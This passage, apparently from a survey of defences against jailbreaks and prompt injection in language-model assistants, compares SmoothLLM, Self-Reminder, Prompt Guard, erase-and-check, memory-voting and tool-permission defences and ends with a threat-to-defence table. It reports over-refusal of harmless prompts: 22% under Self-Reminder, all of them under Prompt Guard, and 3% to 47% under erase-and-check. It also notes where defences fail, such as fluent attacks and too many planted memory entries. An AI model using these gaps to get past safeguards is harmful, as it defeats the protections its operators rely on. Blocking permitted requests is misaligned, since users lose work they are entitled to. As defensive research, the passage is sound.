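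Against nine types of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B, SmoothLLM reduced the average success rate from 34% to 20%. GCG, the attack SmoothLLM was designed to stop, never succeeded on the undefended model. Self-Reminder, which only adds safety instructions to the prompt, reduced the average to 6.4% with about one second of delay. However, it made the model refuse 22% of harmless prompts and had failed completely against Chen and colleagues' white-box attack. A filter called Prompt Guard blocked every jailbreak and every harmless prompt.

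Long prompts make worst-case proofs harder because an attacker can change more text. Suppose an attacker replaces 200 tokens in a 20,000-token document. Certifying a majority vote against this would require each copy to show fewer than 70 of the document's tokens, which is too few to judge most documents. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens.

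Mia and colleagues tested erase-and-check, but not SmoothLLM, on assistants that use tools and store notes. When an attack targeted the assistant's planning, erase-and-check cut harmful final answers from 11.5% to 1.9%, but about 90% of the plans remained unsafe. When the attack planted text in memory, harmful answers fell from 17.3% to 5.8%, but the assistant still retrieved the planted text every time.

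The counting proof can protect an assistant's persistent memory if the defense hides whole entries instead of tokens, as *SMSR* (2026) does. Suppose an assistant has 20 candidate entries, each copy shows five, and an attacker planted two. About 55% of the copies then contain neither planted entry. The length of the entries doesn't affect this share, which avoids the problem with long attacks, but the guarantee ends once the attacker plants more entries than the proof allows. Mia and colleagues note that the tests of *SMSR* rely mainly on synthetic business scenarios and a language model as judge.

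Other methods protect the choice and use of tools. *CAGE* (2026), a paper on certified authorisation for tool-using assistants, cites ToolCert, which gives a lower bound on how often an assistant picks the right tool when an attacker writes some of the tool descriptions. Mia and colleagues describe Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. Progent can block a forbidden action regardless of the prompt, but it doesn't prevent harmful text.

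### Choosing a defence

The table matches the main threats to the defences that suit them.

| Threat | Suitable defence | Type of assurance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two replaced tokens in a known harmful request | Smoothed detector with hidden tokens | Worst-case certificate for each tested request | About 60 verdicts per prompt for one edit and 1,500 for two, in the 40-token example |
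| Short suffix after an unchanged request | Erase-and-check | Certificate, if the filter flags the original request | One check per possible length; wrongful refusals from 3% to 47% in recent tests |
| Long string of gibberish | Perplexity filter, or DR-Smoothing with two copies | Test results; fails if the attacker makes the text fluent or robust to noise | One extra reading, or about twice the response time |
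| Familiar types of jailbreak, when token probabilities are available | Single-pass detection | Test results on replayed attacks | Under half a second on open models; up to 17% false alarms |
| Role-play, rewriting or disguised answers | Trained classifiers that read the prompt and answer together | Red-teaming | Little computation with a probe; more refusals for users who work near the banned subject |
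| Text planted in an assistant's memory | Voting over copies with hidden memory entries | Certificate for a limited number of planted entries | Several runs per query |
| Harmful use of tools | Permission checks on each tool call | Enforced rules, if they are complete and every call passes through them | Work to write and maintain the rules |
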